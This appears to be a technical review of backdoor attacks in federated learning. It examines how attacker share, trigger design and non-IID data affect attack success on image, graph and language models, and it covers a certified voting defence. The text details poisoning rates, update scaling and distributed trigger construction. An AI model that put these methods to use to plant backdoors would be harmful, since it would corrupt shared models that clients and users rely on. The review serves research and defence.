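# Backdoor attacks in federated learning: how attacker share and data distribution change attack success

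## How averaging weakens or preserves a backdoor

Federated learning lets many participants train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data to itself. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the shared model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates to make the next version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) with phones in mind, because the photos and messages on them are good training data but often too private to upload.

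The server cannot see the data behind a client's update, so a malicious client can train on examples it has made itself and try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. Whether this succeeds depends largely on what happens to the malicious update when the server averages it with the other clients' updates.

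### One round of federated averaging

The standard rule for combining updates is federated averaging, and it works in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (weights) $w_t$. Each selected client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for a few passes, and returns the difference $\Delta_k$ between the weights it ends with and the weights it received. The server takes the mean of these differences, counting each client in proportion to its data, and adds the result to the old model:

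$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k \, \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

The factor $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. When it equals 1, the new shared model is the weighted mean of the clients' models. A smaller value moves the shared model only part of the way toward that mean.

Averaging the weights of neural networks does not always produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, and the average performed badly. When both networks started from the same weights and then trained on different data, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. In federated averaging, the server provides this common start by sending every selected client the same weights, $w_t$.

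Research on backdoors often drops the weighting by data size. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give every selected client the same weight in *BackFed*, a benchmark for attacks and defences, because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating how much data it holds. They also note that published studies are split between weighting by data size and weighting equally. With equal weights, one of ten selected clients supplies a tenth of the average. An attacker can gain more influence by sending a larger update or controlling more clients.

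### Backdoors and how to measure them

A trigger may be a patch of pixels in an image, a phrase in a sentence or a small subgraph in a graph. It can also be a naturally occurring feature. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to label cars with racing stripes as birds. To use an artificial trigger, a malicious client adds it to some of its training examples and changes their labels to the target class. It leaves its other examples unchanged so that the model learns the ordinary task as well as the backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of the client's data that is altered. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) put the trigger on 20 of every 64 training examples for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on 5 of every 64 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

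Two numbers describe the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs, not already of the target class, that the model assigns to the target class. In the notation of Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks by several clients with new experiments, it is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[\, f(x \oplus g) = y^{*} \;\middle|\; y \neq y^{*} \,\right]$$

where $f$ is the trained model, $x \oplus g$ is the input $x$ with the trigger $g$ added, $y$ is the true label and $y^{*}$ the attacker's target. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

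The condition $y \neq y^{*}$ excludes test inputs that already belong to the target class, which would otherwise count as successful attacks. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, a failed attack still scored 10% because a tenth of the test images really were birds. Measuring clean accuracy helps distinguish a backdoored model from a broken one, which anyone using it would notice. When Xie and colleagues poisoned every example in the attackers' MNIST batches, the shared model ended up predicting the target digit for any input, so attack success was 100% but clean accuracy was only about 10%.

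An attack success rate recorded while attackers are still sending updates measures how well the backdoor is implanted. To measure how long it lasts, researchers need to run later rounds with only honest clients. Lian and colleagues found no such rounds in twelve of the nineteen studies they reviewed.

### Uneven client data

Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, and non-IID when the distributions differ between clients. Real client data are nearly always non-IID, since a phone holds one person's photos and a hospital holds records of one region's patients. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* that each client trains toward the weights that suit its own data, which may be far from the weights that suit all clients. The average of these models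 can therefore be far from the best shared model, especially after long local training.

Experimenters usually divide an ordinary dataset unevenly among clients, for example by limiting the number of classes each client holds. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 shards of 300 images and gave two shards to each of 100 clients, so most clients held only two digits.

The other common method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) used 100 clients with 500 CIFAR-10 images each. They drew each client's class proportions $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the class mix of the whole population, and chose its images to match. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how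 much the clients' mixes differ, from a single class per client as $\alpha$ approaches zero to the same mix for every client as $\alpha$ grows without limit. In another version, which Li and colleagues also describe, the Dirichlet draw determines how many examples of each class each client gets, so clients differ in size as well as in mix. Two studies with the same $\alpha$ may therefore split the data differently.

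A survey, *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), found the Dirichlet split in 27% of the papers it covered and sharding in 20%. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) still lists the Dirichlet split among the most widely used methods. As a rough guide, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) treats Dirichlet parameter values of about 0.1 to 0.3 as strongly non-IID, 0.3 to 1 as moderately non-IID, and 100 or more as practically IID. Backdoor researchers have not settled on one value. Dao and colleagues list papers that use 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and Xie and colleagues went down to 0.01 for one dataset.

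Some datasets are naturally uneven. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) used EMNIST digits from 3,383 people and made each writer a client. These clients differ in handwriting, whereas both artificial methods vary only the labels.

### Graph neural networks and three kinds of graph structure

Part of the evidence concerns graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds or accounts joined by payments. A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers, a representation, for each node and refines it layer by layer through message passing: in each layer, a node combines its own representation with those of its neighbours. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *More is Better (Mostly)*, an early study of backdoors in such networks under federated learning, write the step for node $v$ in layer $k$ as

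$$z_v^{(k)} = \sigma\!\left( z_v^{(k-1)}, \; \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{ z_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N_v \}\big) \right)$$

where $N_v$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, AGG is a function that pools their representations and $\sigma$ is an activation function. After $k$ layers a node's representation carries information from everything within $k$ steps of it. If the task is to classify nodes, the network can stop there. If the task is to classify whole graphs, for instance to predict a property of a molecule, a last step called readout pools all the node representations into one, in the simplest case by adding them up.

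"Graph structure" can mean three things in this literature, and a finding about one need not hold for the others. It can mean the shape of each data item. Xu and colleagues, for example, divided collections of small molecular graphs among five clients, much as other researchers divide photographs. It can also mean the way one large graph is split among clients. A bank knows only its own customers' transactions, so it trains on a fragment of the payment network. Finally, it can mean the communication graph, which shows which clients exchange updates when there is no central server. Lian and colleagues warn against confusing graph data with a communication graph. Clients can classify molecular graphs through a central server, or photographs by exchanging models with their neighbours.

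### Push and push-back

A small example with invented numbers shows why the number of attackers might or might not matter. Suppose ten equally weighted clients take part in every round, and a single number measures how far the shared model has moved toward the backdoor. Each attacker pushes that number up by 1, and each honest client pushes it down by 0.2 by training on clean data.

The average change per round is $0.10 - 0.18 = -0.08$ with one attacker and nine honest clients, so the backdoor fades, but $0.20 - 0.16 = +0.04$ with two attackers and eight honest clients, so it grows. For an attacker share $s$ (malicious clients divided by all clients), the change is $s - 0.2(1 - s)$, which is zero at $s = 1/6$, or about 17%. Below that share, the backdoor weakens every round, even if the attack continues.

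The break-even point is sensitive to the invented numbers. It would rise to about 29% if honest clients pushed back by 0.4, and fall to about 2% if each attacker multiplied its update by ten.

There is good evidence that honest clients' updates weaken a backdoor, though nobody has measured this effect as a constant. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed that averaging cancels most of what a naively poisoned model contributes and that the shared model soon loses the backdoor. Most honest clients never encounter the trigger, so they largely overwrite the backdoor as a side effect of training on their own data. They can also counter it directly. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the attacked inputs and use them to correct the model.

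The model makes four assumptions:

- All attackers push the same way. Clients that train on different triggers, or on very different data, may add little to one another's effect or get in one another's way.
- The server takes a plain average. Robust aggregation rules, which discard or shrink suspicious updates, break the link between the number of attackers and their weight.
- Every client receives the same average. Without a server, each client mixes only with its neighbours, and a backdoor can be strong in one part of the network and weak in another.
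- Honest clients push back equally, whatever data they hold and however strong the backdoor already is.

The disagreements in the evidence turn mostly on these four points.

The effect of averaging in a given round depends on the attackers' share of the clients that take part in that round. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 at random. On average it draws one attacker, but about a third of rounds have none and about a quarter have two or more. In the illustration, the backdoor would weaken over the long run but still strengthen in about one round out of four. Many experimenters remove this randomness by including every attacker in every round, which makes a small attacker share have the effect of a much larger one.

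### Three early papers

The first influential experiments, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in 2018, focused on what a single client could do. They reasoned that when the shared model is close to convergence, the honest updates are small and point in different directions, so they nearly cancel. An attacker can then scale up its own update to offset the averaging, by a factor of 100 in their setup, and almost entirely replace the shared model with its own. On CIFAR-10, one such update raised backdoor success to nearly 100%, after which it gradually declined. They also tested different attacker shares over 100 rounds and found that success rose with the share. An attacker that controlled 1% of clients and scaled its updates did as well as one that controlled 20% and only poisoned data. On a word-prediction task with about 80,000 Reddit users, 8 attackers that scaled their updates reached 50% success.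 Poisoning data alone required 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of clients (about 2,000) according to its results section.

A year later, Sun and colleagues doubted that such attacks would work as well under realistic conditions. They sampled 30 writers per round from the EMNIST dataset and had attackers train the model to classify certain people's 7s as 1s. They compared attacker shares of 3.3% and 0.33%, or one attacker in every round and one attacker every ten rounds. They concluded that success "largely depends on the fraction of adversaries", and it deteriorated once the share fell below 1%. The attackers also scaled their updates, so weak attacks don't explain the result. At the lower share, the nine honest rounds between malicious updates gave honest clients' updates time to weaken the backdoor.

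Xie and colleagues introduced the distributed attack in 2020. They split a global trigger into local triggers, typically four small bars of pixels, gave one to each of four malicious clients, and tested the shared model on the whole trigger. They compared this with an attack in which a single client trained on the whole trigger, keeping the total number of poisoned pixels about the same. The distributed attack was more successful on all four of their datasets. In one MNIST test, it still succeeded on 89% of triggered inputs 50 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 21% for the single-client attack. The distributed attack's success under plain averaging also stayed stable as they varied $\alpha$ from 0.08 to 10.

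They credited the result to splitting the trigger, but the comparison also changed the number of attackers. In the experiments where attackers joined every round, four of the ten participants were malicious when the trigger was split, and only one was when it was not. In the illustration above, that is the difference between +0.28 and -0.08 per round.

In November 2026, Lian and colleagues added the missing comparison, four attackers who all train on the complete trigger, to separate the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every run, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers had a much smaller effect. They also partly repeated Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with scaled updates and measured the attack success that remained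 after 100 honest rounds. Four clients with local triggers kept 8.5 points more success than a single client that attacked once, which reproduces the original advantage, and four clients with the complete trigger kept 22.8 points more. A single client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the four clients with the complete trigger, so much of the benefit of extra attackers in this setting came from the extra malicious updates.

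The three early papers suggested that more attackers make a backdoor attack more successful. *Curse or Redemption?* (Zawad, Ali and colleagues, 2021) described this as the conclusion of almost all existing work, naming these three papers among others. It then reported experiments on unevenly distributed data in which this did not hold.

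## The case that more attackers make a stronger backdoor

The most detailed case that more attackers make a stronger backdoor is *More is Better (Mostly)* (Xu and colleagues, 2022), whose title summarizes its results. It appeared a year after Zawad and colleagues disputed that view, and its experiments used graphs rather than images. *Unveiling the Threat* (Xu, Koffas and Picek, 2024) extended the experiments to social networks. Both papers compare a distributed attack with a single-client attack, as Xie and colleagues did.

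### Five clients, then a hundred

The 2022 experiments used three collections of small graphs. NCI1 (4,110 graphs) and PROTEINS_full (1,113 graphs) represent molecular structures and have two classes each. TRIANGLES has 45,000 artificial graphs in ten classes. The 2024 paper added COLLAB, 5,000 networks of scientific collaborators, and IMDB-BINARY, 1,000 networks of film actors. The task was always to classify whole graphs.

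Xu and colleagues trained three kinds of graph neural network, which differ in how a node pools its neighbours' representations. A graph convolutional network (GCN) weights neighbours by their number of connections, and a graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each one. GraphSAGE uses a separate pooling function, such as a mean.

Most runs had five clients, because dividing the smaller datasets further left each client with too few graphs to train on without overfitting. Two of the five clients were malicious in one set of runs and three in another. TRIANGLES was large enough for runs with 10, 20 and 100 clients as well. Every client took part in every round and the attackers attacked each time, so the attacker share in each average was the same as the overall share. The server took a plain average, although there were also separate tests with defences. Client data were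 non-IID, with the degree of unevenness fixed for each dataset, and each result is the mean of ten repetitions.

### Triggers made of random subgraphs

Xu and colleagues made a local trigger by randomly connecting a small set of nodes, joining each pair with a fixed probability (the trigger density, 0.8 by default). The trigger had a fifth as many nodes as the dataset's average graph, or about six for NCI1 and four for TRIANGLES. A malicious client poisoned 20% of its training graphs. In each one, it randomly picked as many nodes as the trigger had, replaced the edges among them with the trigger's edges and changed the graph's label to the target class.

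For images, Xie and colleagues cut a whole trigger into parts. Dividing a graph into subgraphs is computationally hard, so Xu and colleagues instead generated one local trigger per malicious client and combined these into the global trigger. The global trigger therefore grows with the number of attackers. On NCI1, where graphs average 30 nodes, it has up to about 12 nodes with two attackers and 18 with three.

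### Success as the number of attackers rises

With two attackers among five clients, the distributed attack matched or beat the single-client attack on all three datasets and all three networks, except for GCN on TRIANGLES. The distributed attack became more successful in most cases with three attackers. On NCI1 with GAT, its lead over the single-client attack grew from 17.54 to 20.65 percentage points. Xu and colleagues found that the distributed attack's success on COLLAB with GCN was about 15% higher with three attackers than with two.

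In the runs with 10 and 20 clients, Xu and colleagues kept the share of attackers at 40% or 60%, so the number of attackers rose with the number of clients. The distributed attack's success held steady, which suggests that the share of attackers matters rather than the count. This is expected under federated averaging, where eight attackers among 20 clients carry the same weight as two among five. The single-client attack's success fell sharply, since its one attacker now supplied a tenth or a twentieth of the average instead of a fifth.

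The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for the 100-client runs on TRIANGLES, which used smaller attacker shares. The single-client rows always have one attacker, and their columns show how many local triggers its trigger combined.

| Network | Attack | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Distributed | 2.03 | 1.39 | 1.06 | 1.95 |
| GCN | Single-client | 6.50 | 1.36 | 1.28 | 1.52 |
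| GAT | Distributed | 3.91 | 3.65 | 6.97 | 8.01 |
| GAT | Single-client | 1.48 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| GraphSAGE | Distributed | 6.89 | 8.80 | 10.93 | 20.49 |
| GraphSAGE | Single-client | 7.64 | 2.85 | 2.87 | 5.53 |

With GraphSAGE, the distributed attack's success tripled as the share of attackers rose from 5% to 20%. It doubled from a low base with GAT and did not rise with GCN. The authors conclude that the distributed attack is still effective at a 20% share, but only the GraphSAGE results support this. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%, and only two of the twelve distributed results are above that. At the smallest share, one attacker did better than five on two of the three networks, which suggests that many of these small figures reflect ordinary errors or chance rather than a working backdoor.

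### What "mostly" covers

The exceptions are mainly in the single-client attack. When the global trigger combined three parts instead of two, the attack's success with that trigger usually rose on the three original datasets, but its success with individual local triggers stayed about the same or fell. On the two social-network datasets, its success with the global trigger also fell, most clearly for GCN and GraphSAGE.

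Xu and colleagues suggest that a single poisoned model may lack the capacity to learn a larger trigger with more parts, whereas a distributed attack spreads the parts over several models. This is plausible, but one of their own results fits it poorly. With two attackers, the single-client attack on GraphSAGE did about as well as the distributed one, which they attribute to GraphSAGE's spare capacity. Yet GraphSAGE was among the networks on which the single-client attack weakened most when the trigger grew.

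Extra attackers can also make the attack easier to notice by reducing clean accuracy further. In the 2022 experiments, clean accuracy usually fell by only about 2 points. But for the distributed attack on TRIANGLES with GraphSAGE, the drop grew from 4.45 points with two attackers to 5.74 with three, and on COLLAB with GCN from 3.46 to 7.37. The single-client attack on TRIANGLES reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount in both cases (3.31 and 3.24 points).

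### One part of the trigger is often enough

In Xie and colleagues' image experiments, when a single client trained on the whole (global) trigger, its parts (local triggers) worked much less well than the whole. In Xu and colleagues' graph experiments, any one local trigger often worked about as well as the global trigger, even when the only attacker had trained on all the parts together. To check this, they tested the malicious client's own model before averaging, using GraphSAGE on the NCI1 dataset. That model already responded to each local trigger separately, and averaging carried this response into the shared model.

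Their explanation is that the parts of an image trigger sit within three pixels of one another, so a model learns them as one pattern. The parts of a graph trigger land on random nodes, often far apart, so the model learns each part separately. Local triggers also did nearly as well as the global one in most distributed attacks. On PROTEINS_full, however, the global trigger sometimes did better than any of its parts, although no client had trained on the whole trigger.

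The local triggers may also be more alike than the word "distributed" suggests. A four-node trigger with a density of 0.8 has, on average, about five of its six possible edges, and two such triggers generated independently have exactly the same shape about a quarter of the time. The attackers may therefore all be training the model to react to a small, dense cluster. If so, they push the shared model in much the same direction, and extra attackers should help most when that happens.

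Trigger design mattered more than the number of attackers did in the 100-client runs. On TRIANGLES with GraphSAGE and two attackers out of five, enlarging each local trigger from 15% to 30% of the average graph (from about three nodes to six) raised the distributed attack's success from 9% to 80%. With three attackers, increasing the trigger density from 0.5 to 0.8 raised success from 30.10% to 47.96%. TRIANGLES graphs have an average density of 0.16, so a denser trigger stands out more. Density had little effect on the single-client attack. A higher poisoning rate also raised attack success, but less than a larger trigger did.

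### What else changes when attackers are added

In these experiments, adding attackers also changes other variables. Each malicious client poisons a fifth of its own graphs, so moving from two attackers to three raises the poisoned share of all training data from roughly 8% to 12%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the distributed attack uses more poisoned data. The third attacker also replaces an honest client whose updates would have counteracted the backdoor, and it adds another part to the global trigger.

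The single-client attack, by contrast, always has one attacker, and only its trigger grows. The distributed attack's 17.54-point lead on NCI1 is therefore the lead of two attackers over one, and its 20.65-point lead is that of three over one. In the earlier illustration of push and push-back, one attacker among five clients moves the model by +0.04 per round, two by +0.28 and three by +0.52. Plain averaging would therefore give the distributed attack a growing lead even if splitting the trigger had no benefit.

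A further complication is that the global trigger grows with the number of attackers, and a larger trigger is easier for the model to recognise at test time. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the random-subgraph attack on six datasets with 20% attackers, using either all the local triggers combined, as in the original method, or a fixed trigger of four nodes. Success rates were 9 to 22 percentage points higher with the combined trigger.

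Trigger growth cannot fully explain attack success, however. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of clients from five to 20 and kept the attacker share at 40%, the global trigger grew from two parts to eight, but success did not rise. A smaller share of clients supported each part, which may have offset the effect of the larger trigger.

Lian and colleagues' later comparison on images avoids the problem because every attacker had the complete trigger. Together with the graph results, it supports the claim that a larger total malicious contribution makes a stronger backdoor. There is less support for the claim that spreading the same contribution over more clients strengthens the backdoor, since one client attacking repeatedly did almost as well.

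### More attackers with a fixed trigger

Yang and colleagues also provide a better test of attacker share on graphs, because they kept the trigger size fixed while adding attackers. They used 40 clients (20 for MUTAG, their smallest dataset) and randomly selected half of them each round. Each malicious client poisoned half of its graphs.

They compared three kinds of trigger: a single subgraph shared by all attackers, a different random subgraph for each attacker, and an optimised trigger of their own. For the last of these, each attacker trains a generator that chooses which nodes of a graph to alter and how to alter them. At test time all three attacks used a complete subgraph, in which every node is joined to every other. These are the success rates for four-node triggers, averaged over the six datasets:

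| Trigger | 10% attackers | 20% attackers | 30% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared subgraph | 33.5% | 41.3% | 48.5% |
| Separate random subgraphs | 45.0% | 52.8% | 61.8% |
| Optimised | 86.2% | 87.5% | 93.5% |

These success rates may not be comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues put the trigger on all test graphs, apparently including those already in the target class. The changes along each row are more informative. With the shared trigger, success rose with both increases in the number of attackers on all six datasets, although an extra attacker neither enlarged the trigger nor added a new part to it. At other trigger sizes, success sometimes fell as attackers were added. On PROTEINS with separate three-node triggers, it went from 34% to 47% and then back to 41%. The poisoned share of all training graphs still rose with the number of attackers, from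 about 5% to 15%.

The optimised trigger gained less from extra attackers, largely because it needed few. When Yang and colleagues cut the poisoning rate to 10%, four attackers reached 74% to 90% success, depending on the dataset and the version of the attack, and one attacker reached 67% to 78%. Success also changed little when they varied the total number of clients but kept the attacker share fixed, or when they gave each client graphs of only one class.

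Later tests of the same attacks were much less favourable to the attacker. In *Hide and Find*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept four attackers (two for the DD protein dataset) and added honest clients, which lowered the attacker share from 20% to 10% and then 5%. Averaged over their six datasets, success fell from 34% to 12% and then 10% with separate random subgraphs, and from 56% to 27% and then 19% with the optimised trigger. Because the number of attackers stayed the same, this is further evidence that success depends on their share. If the same graphs were divided among more clients, each attacker would also have had less data to poison.

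The two papers report very different success rates for the optimised trigger. On DD, with 10% attackers and a poisoning rate of 10%, Yang and colleagues report about 75% success and Liu and colleagues report 5%. Liu and colleagues allowed the attack to alter only a tenth of each node's features, used a different network and trained for 40 rounds instead of 200. Any of these differences could have weakened the attack. Yang and colleagues also used a broader measure of success, which may account for part of the gap.

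Liu and colleagues also introduced an attack whose success barely depended on attacker share, averaging 97% at a 20% share and 96% at 5%. But this attack does not rely only on what the model learned during training, because the attackers keep adjusting their changes to test graphs afterward until the finished model gives the target answer. In the same tests, a rival method that poisoned no training data reached 99% to 100% success on three of the six datasets at every share. The new attack's steady success across attacker shares is therefore weak evidence that a small group can implant a lasting backdoor.

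### A guarantee that does not depend on the number of attackers

The existing defences that Yang and colleagues tried did not stop their optimised trigger, so they developed a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It operates on the finished model, so the guarantee holds however many attackers took part in training.

To classify a graph, the defender divides it into $T$ subgraphs. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns a node's identifier into a number, assigns each edge and each node's features to exactly one subgraph. The model classifies every subgraph, and the most common class becomes the prediction for the whole graph.

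An attacker who changes one edge or one node's features affects only one subgraph, and so at most one vote. That vote can move from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. Suppose a clean graph's true class $y$ leads with $T_y$ votes and the runner-up $z$ has $T_z$. The answer then stays correct as long as the trigger changes no more than

$$m^{*} = \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z + \mathbb{1}(y < z) - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

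nodes and edges in total. The term $\mathbb{1}(y<z)$ is 1 if $y$ has the lower class number and 0 otherwise, because the lower number wins a tie. With 30 subgraphs and a vote of 22 to 8, $m^{*}$ is 6 or 7. A four-node trigger that changes all four nodes and all six edges between them has a size of 10, so that margin would not be enough, but a vote of 26 to 4 would.

Yang and colleagues prove that this holds with certainty for any backdoored model and any trigger up to that size, and that no larger bound is possible without more information about the model. However, many graphs do not produce a wide enough margin. On BITCOIN, a set of transaction graphs, the undefended model's clean accuracy was 73%. The defence could guarantee a correct answer against triggers of size 13 for only 44% of test graphs with 30 subgraphs, and 58% with 50 subgraphs.

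Attacker share does not appear in the formula, though it could affect the votes. The proportion of graphs with a guarantee was similar at all three attacker shares, with a slight drop at 30%. The defence also stopped all the triggered graphs that had previously succeeded in the paper's own attack, whatever the share. That result was measured on one attack, and the theorem does not guarantee it for all others.

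### Thresholds and ceilings

An extra attacker makes a large difference in some studies and almost none in others, and the number of attackers already present may help explain why. *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested one to four malicious clients among the ten drawn each round. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, attack success after ten rounds was 69.05% with one attacker, 82.24% with two, 83.88% with three and 85.54% with four. The second attacker added 13 percentage points, while the third and fourth added less than 2 each.

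Ten rounds is a short attack, and Lin and colleagues observed that the backdoor grew faster with more attackers. In their main comparison, the same type of attack reached 96.70% on CIFAR-10 without a defence. A larger group's advantage may therefore be partly speed, which a smaller group could make up for with more rounds. The pattern was different on MNIST, where one attacker had achieved nothing after ten rounds, while two or more planted the backdoor.

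Newer work contains both patterns. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* reports that, in a 2025 test on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, a backdoor was already strong with 10% attackers and succeeded close to 100% of the time with 15% or 25%. In *FedGraph* (2026), which studies language model fine-tuning, a standard data-poisoning attack under plain averaging succeeded 13.27% of the time with one malicious client, 15.31% with two and 72.63% with three.

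These figures are consistent with an S-shaped curve. Another attacker changes little below a threshold share, can turn failure into success near it, and adds little once the backdoor works on most inputs. The threshold depends on the trigger, the model and the amount of poisoned data, and it can be low. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) found that a modest fraction of clients was enough to backdoor a language model when each of those clients had poisoned 10% of its data.

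### Whether a larger group leaves a longer-lasting backdoor

The Tiny-ImageNet experiments also suggested that a backdoor lasts longer when a larger group of attackers plants it. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* even calls the backdoor effectively irreversible under standard averaging once the attacker share passes a small threshold.

Yang and colleagues trained their backdoored graph models for 200 more rounds on clean graphs only, and the effect of attacker share then depended on the size of the trigger. With three-node triggers, the backdoors planted by 30% attackers were still stronger than those planted by 10% on all six datasets. With five-node triggers, they were weaker on all six, as average success fell from 93% to 67% for 30% attackers but only from 86% to 81% for 10%. Yang and colleagues note that the backdoor persisted when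 the trigger was not large, but they do not explain why the larger group's advantage disappeared.

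## The case that more attackers can weaken a backdoor

The main evidence that extra attackers can lower attack success comes from *Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for federated graph neural networks. *Bkd-FedGNN* varied the number of attackers and seven other factors, and found that success rose with more attackers for some networks and fell for others. (A different Liu and colleagues wrote *Hide and Find*.) The study first appeared in 2023, and the 2025 version keeps the original discussion of attacker numbers but adds a summary that contradicts part of it.

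### One to five attackers among five clients

The benchmark covers 13 datasets. Seven are single large graphs: three citation networks, two co-author networks and two networks of Amazon products that customers buy together. Each client holds a piece of the graph, and the task is to classify its nodes. The other six are collections of small graphs, mostly molecules and proteins, and the task is to classify whole graphs. The benchmark uses the same three graph neural networks as Xu and colleagues: GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE.

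Liu, Lai and colleagues ran 1,725 configurations five times each, for more than 8,000 runs. Of these configurations, 585 compare trigger types and positions, and the other 1,140 change one factor at a time while holding the rest at a default. They tested five different numbers of attackers on each combination of 13 datasets and three networks, which makes 195 configurations, about a ninth of the total.

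There were always five clients, and all of them took part in every round. With one to five attackers, the attacker share ranged from 20% to 100%, and three or more attackers formed a majority. Even the lowest share was six times the larger of the two shares that Sun and colleagues compared. Each attacker poisoned its own data independently, whereas Xu and colleagues had combined the attackers' local triggers into a global one for testing.

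By default, the trigger was a random subgraph placed on random nodes, the poisoning rate was 10% and the data were IID. The trigger had three nodes in node tasks. In graph tasks, it had 10% as many nodes as the average graph, or 30% on two datasets. Some triggers were therefore very small, since graphs in the AIDS collection of molecules average about 16 nodes, and 10% of that is one or two nodes. Xu and colleagues had used triggers twice as large relative to the graph, and twice the poisoning rate.

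### Conflicting summaries of the same experiments

In the main text, Liu, Lai and colleagues describe the effect of extra attackers separately for each network. In the appendix, which plots the 13 datasets separately, they describe it by task, reporting that extra attackers lower attack success in node classification and raise it in graph classification. The table compares the two descriptions.

| Task | Network | Main text | Appendix |
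|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | GCN | Rises | Falls |
| Node classification | GAT | Rises | Falls |
| Node classification | GraphSAGE | Falls | Falls |
| Graph classification | GCN | Falls | Rises |
| Graph classification | GAT | Rises | Rises |
| Graph classification | GraphSAGE | Rises | Rises |

The descriptions disagree on three of the six rows. The 2025 version adds a list of takeaways, including that more malicious clients mean higher attack performance, with no exception for any task or network.

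The choice of data may explain some of this difference. The main text shows only one plot of attacker numbers per task, so attack success on a network could rise in that plot and still fall on most of the datasets in the appendix. The appendix describes a single trend for all three networks, which could hide exceptions.

In all three summaries, attack success rises with more attackers for GAT and GraphSAGE in graph classification, which agrees with most of what Xu and colleagues found. The only decline that appears in both the main text and the appendix is for GraphSAGE in node classification. Only the main text supports the more striking claim that the choice of network decides whether extra attackers help.

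### Two success rates, and why one can fall misleadingly

Most studies test the shared model on one set of triggered inputs. Liu, Lai and colleagues instead measured success client by client and averaged the results over two groups. Let $a_i$ be the share of client $i$'s triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class $\tau$:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{|D_p^i|} \sum_{j \in D_p^i} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_j^i = \tau\big]$$

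Here $D_p^i$ is the client's set of triggered inputs and $\hat{y}_j^i$ the predicted class of input $j$. With $K$ clients, of which $M$ are malicious, the benchmark's attack success rate (ASR) is the average over the set of malicious clients $C_m$, and its transferred attack success rate (TASR) is the average over the set of normal clients $C_n$:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i \in C_m} a_i \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TASR} = \frac{1}{K-M} \sum_{i \in C_n} a_i$$

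The ASR therefore measures the backdoor's success on the attackers' own data, and the TASR measures its success on clients that poisoned nothing. Liu, Lai and colleagues give 24.52% in a node task and 61.86% in a graph task as examples of transferred success. When all five clients are malicious, $K - M$ is zero, so the TASR is undefined.

Adding an attacker moves one client from the second group to the first, so both averages change even if the model does not. Suppose that with one attacker the backdoor works on 90%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 40% of the triggered inputs of clients A to E. The clients become malicious in that order, and each new attacker raises success by 2 percentage points on every client's data. These invented figures give:

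| Attackers | ASR (malicious clients) | TASR (normal clients) | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 57.5% | 64% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 52.0% | 66% |
| 3 | 80.7% | 49.0% | 68% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 46.0% | 70% |
| 5 | 72.0% | undefined | 72% |

The backdoor gets stronger on every client's data, yet both of the benchmark's success rates fall. If the clients became malicious in the opposite order, the ASR would start at 40% and rise by more than the backdoor had strengthened. A change in the ASR is therefore weak evidence of a change in the backdoor's strength unless the clients are very similar.

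Clients should differ less than in this example when the data is IID, which is the benchmark's default. The bias also depends on how the experimenter picks the attackers. Picking them at random in each repetition would turn most of the bias into noise, but always making the same client malicious first would preserve it.

An average over all clients avoids the problem, and it can be calculated from the two published rates whenever at least one client is honest:

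$$\bar{a} = \frac{M}{K}\,\mathrm{ASR} + \frac{K-M}{K}\,\mathrm{TASR}$$

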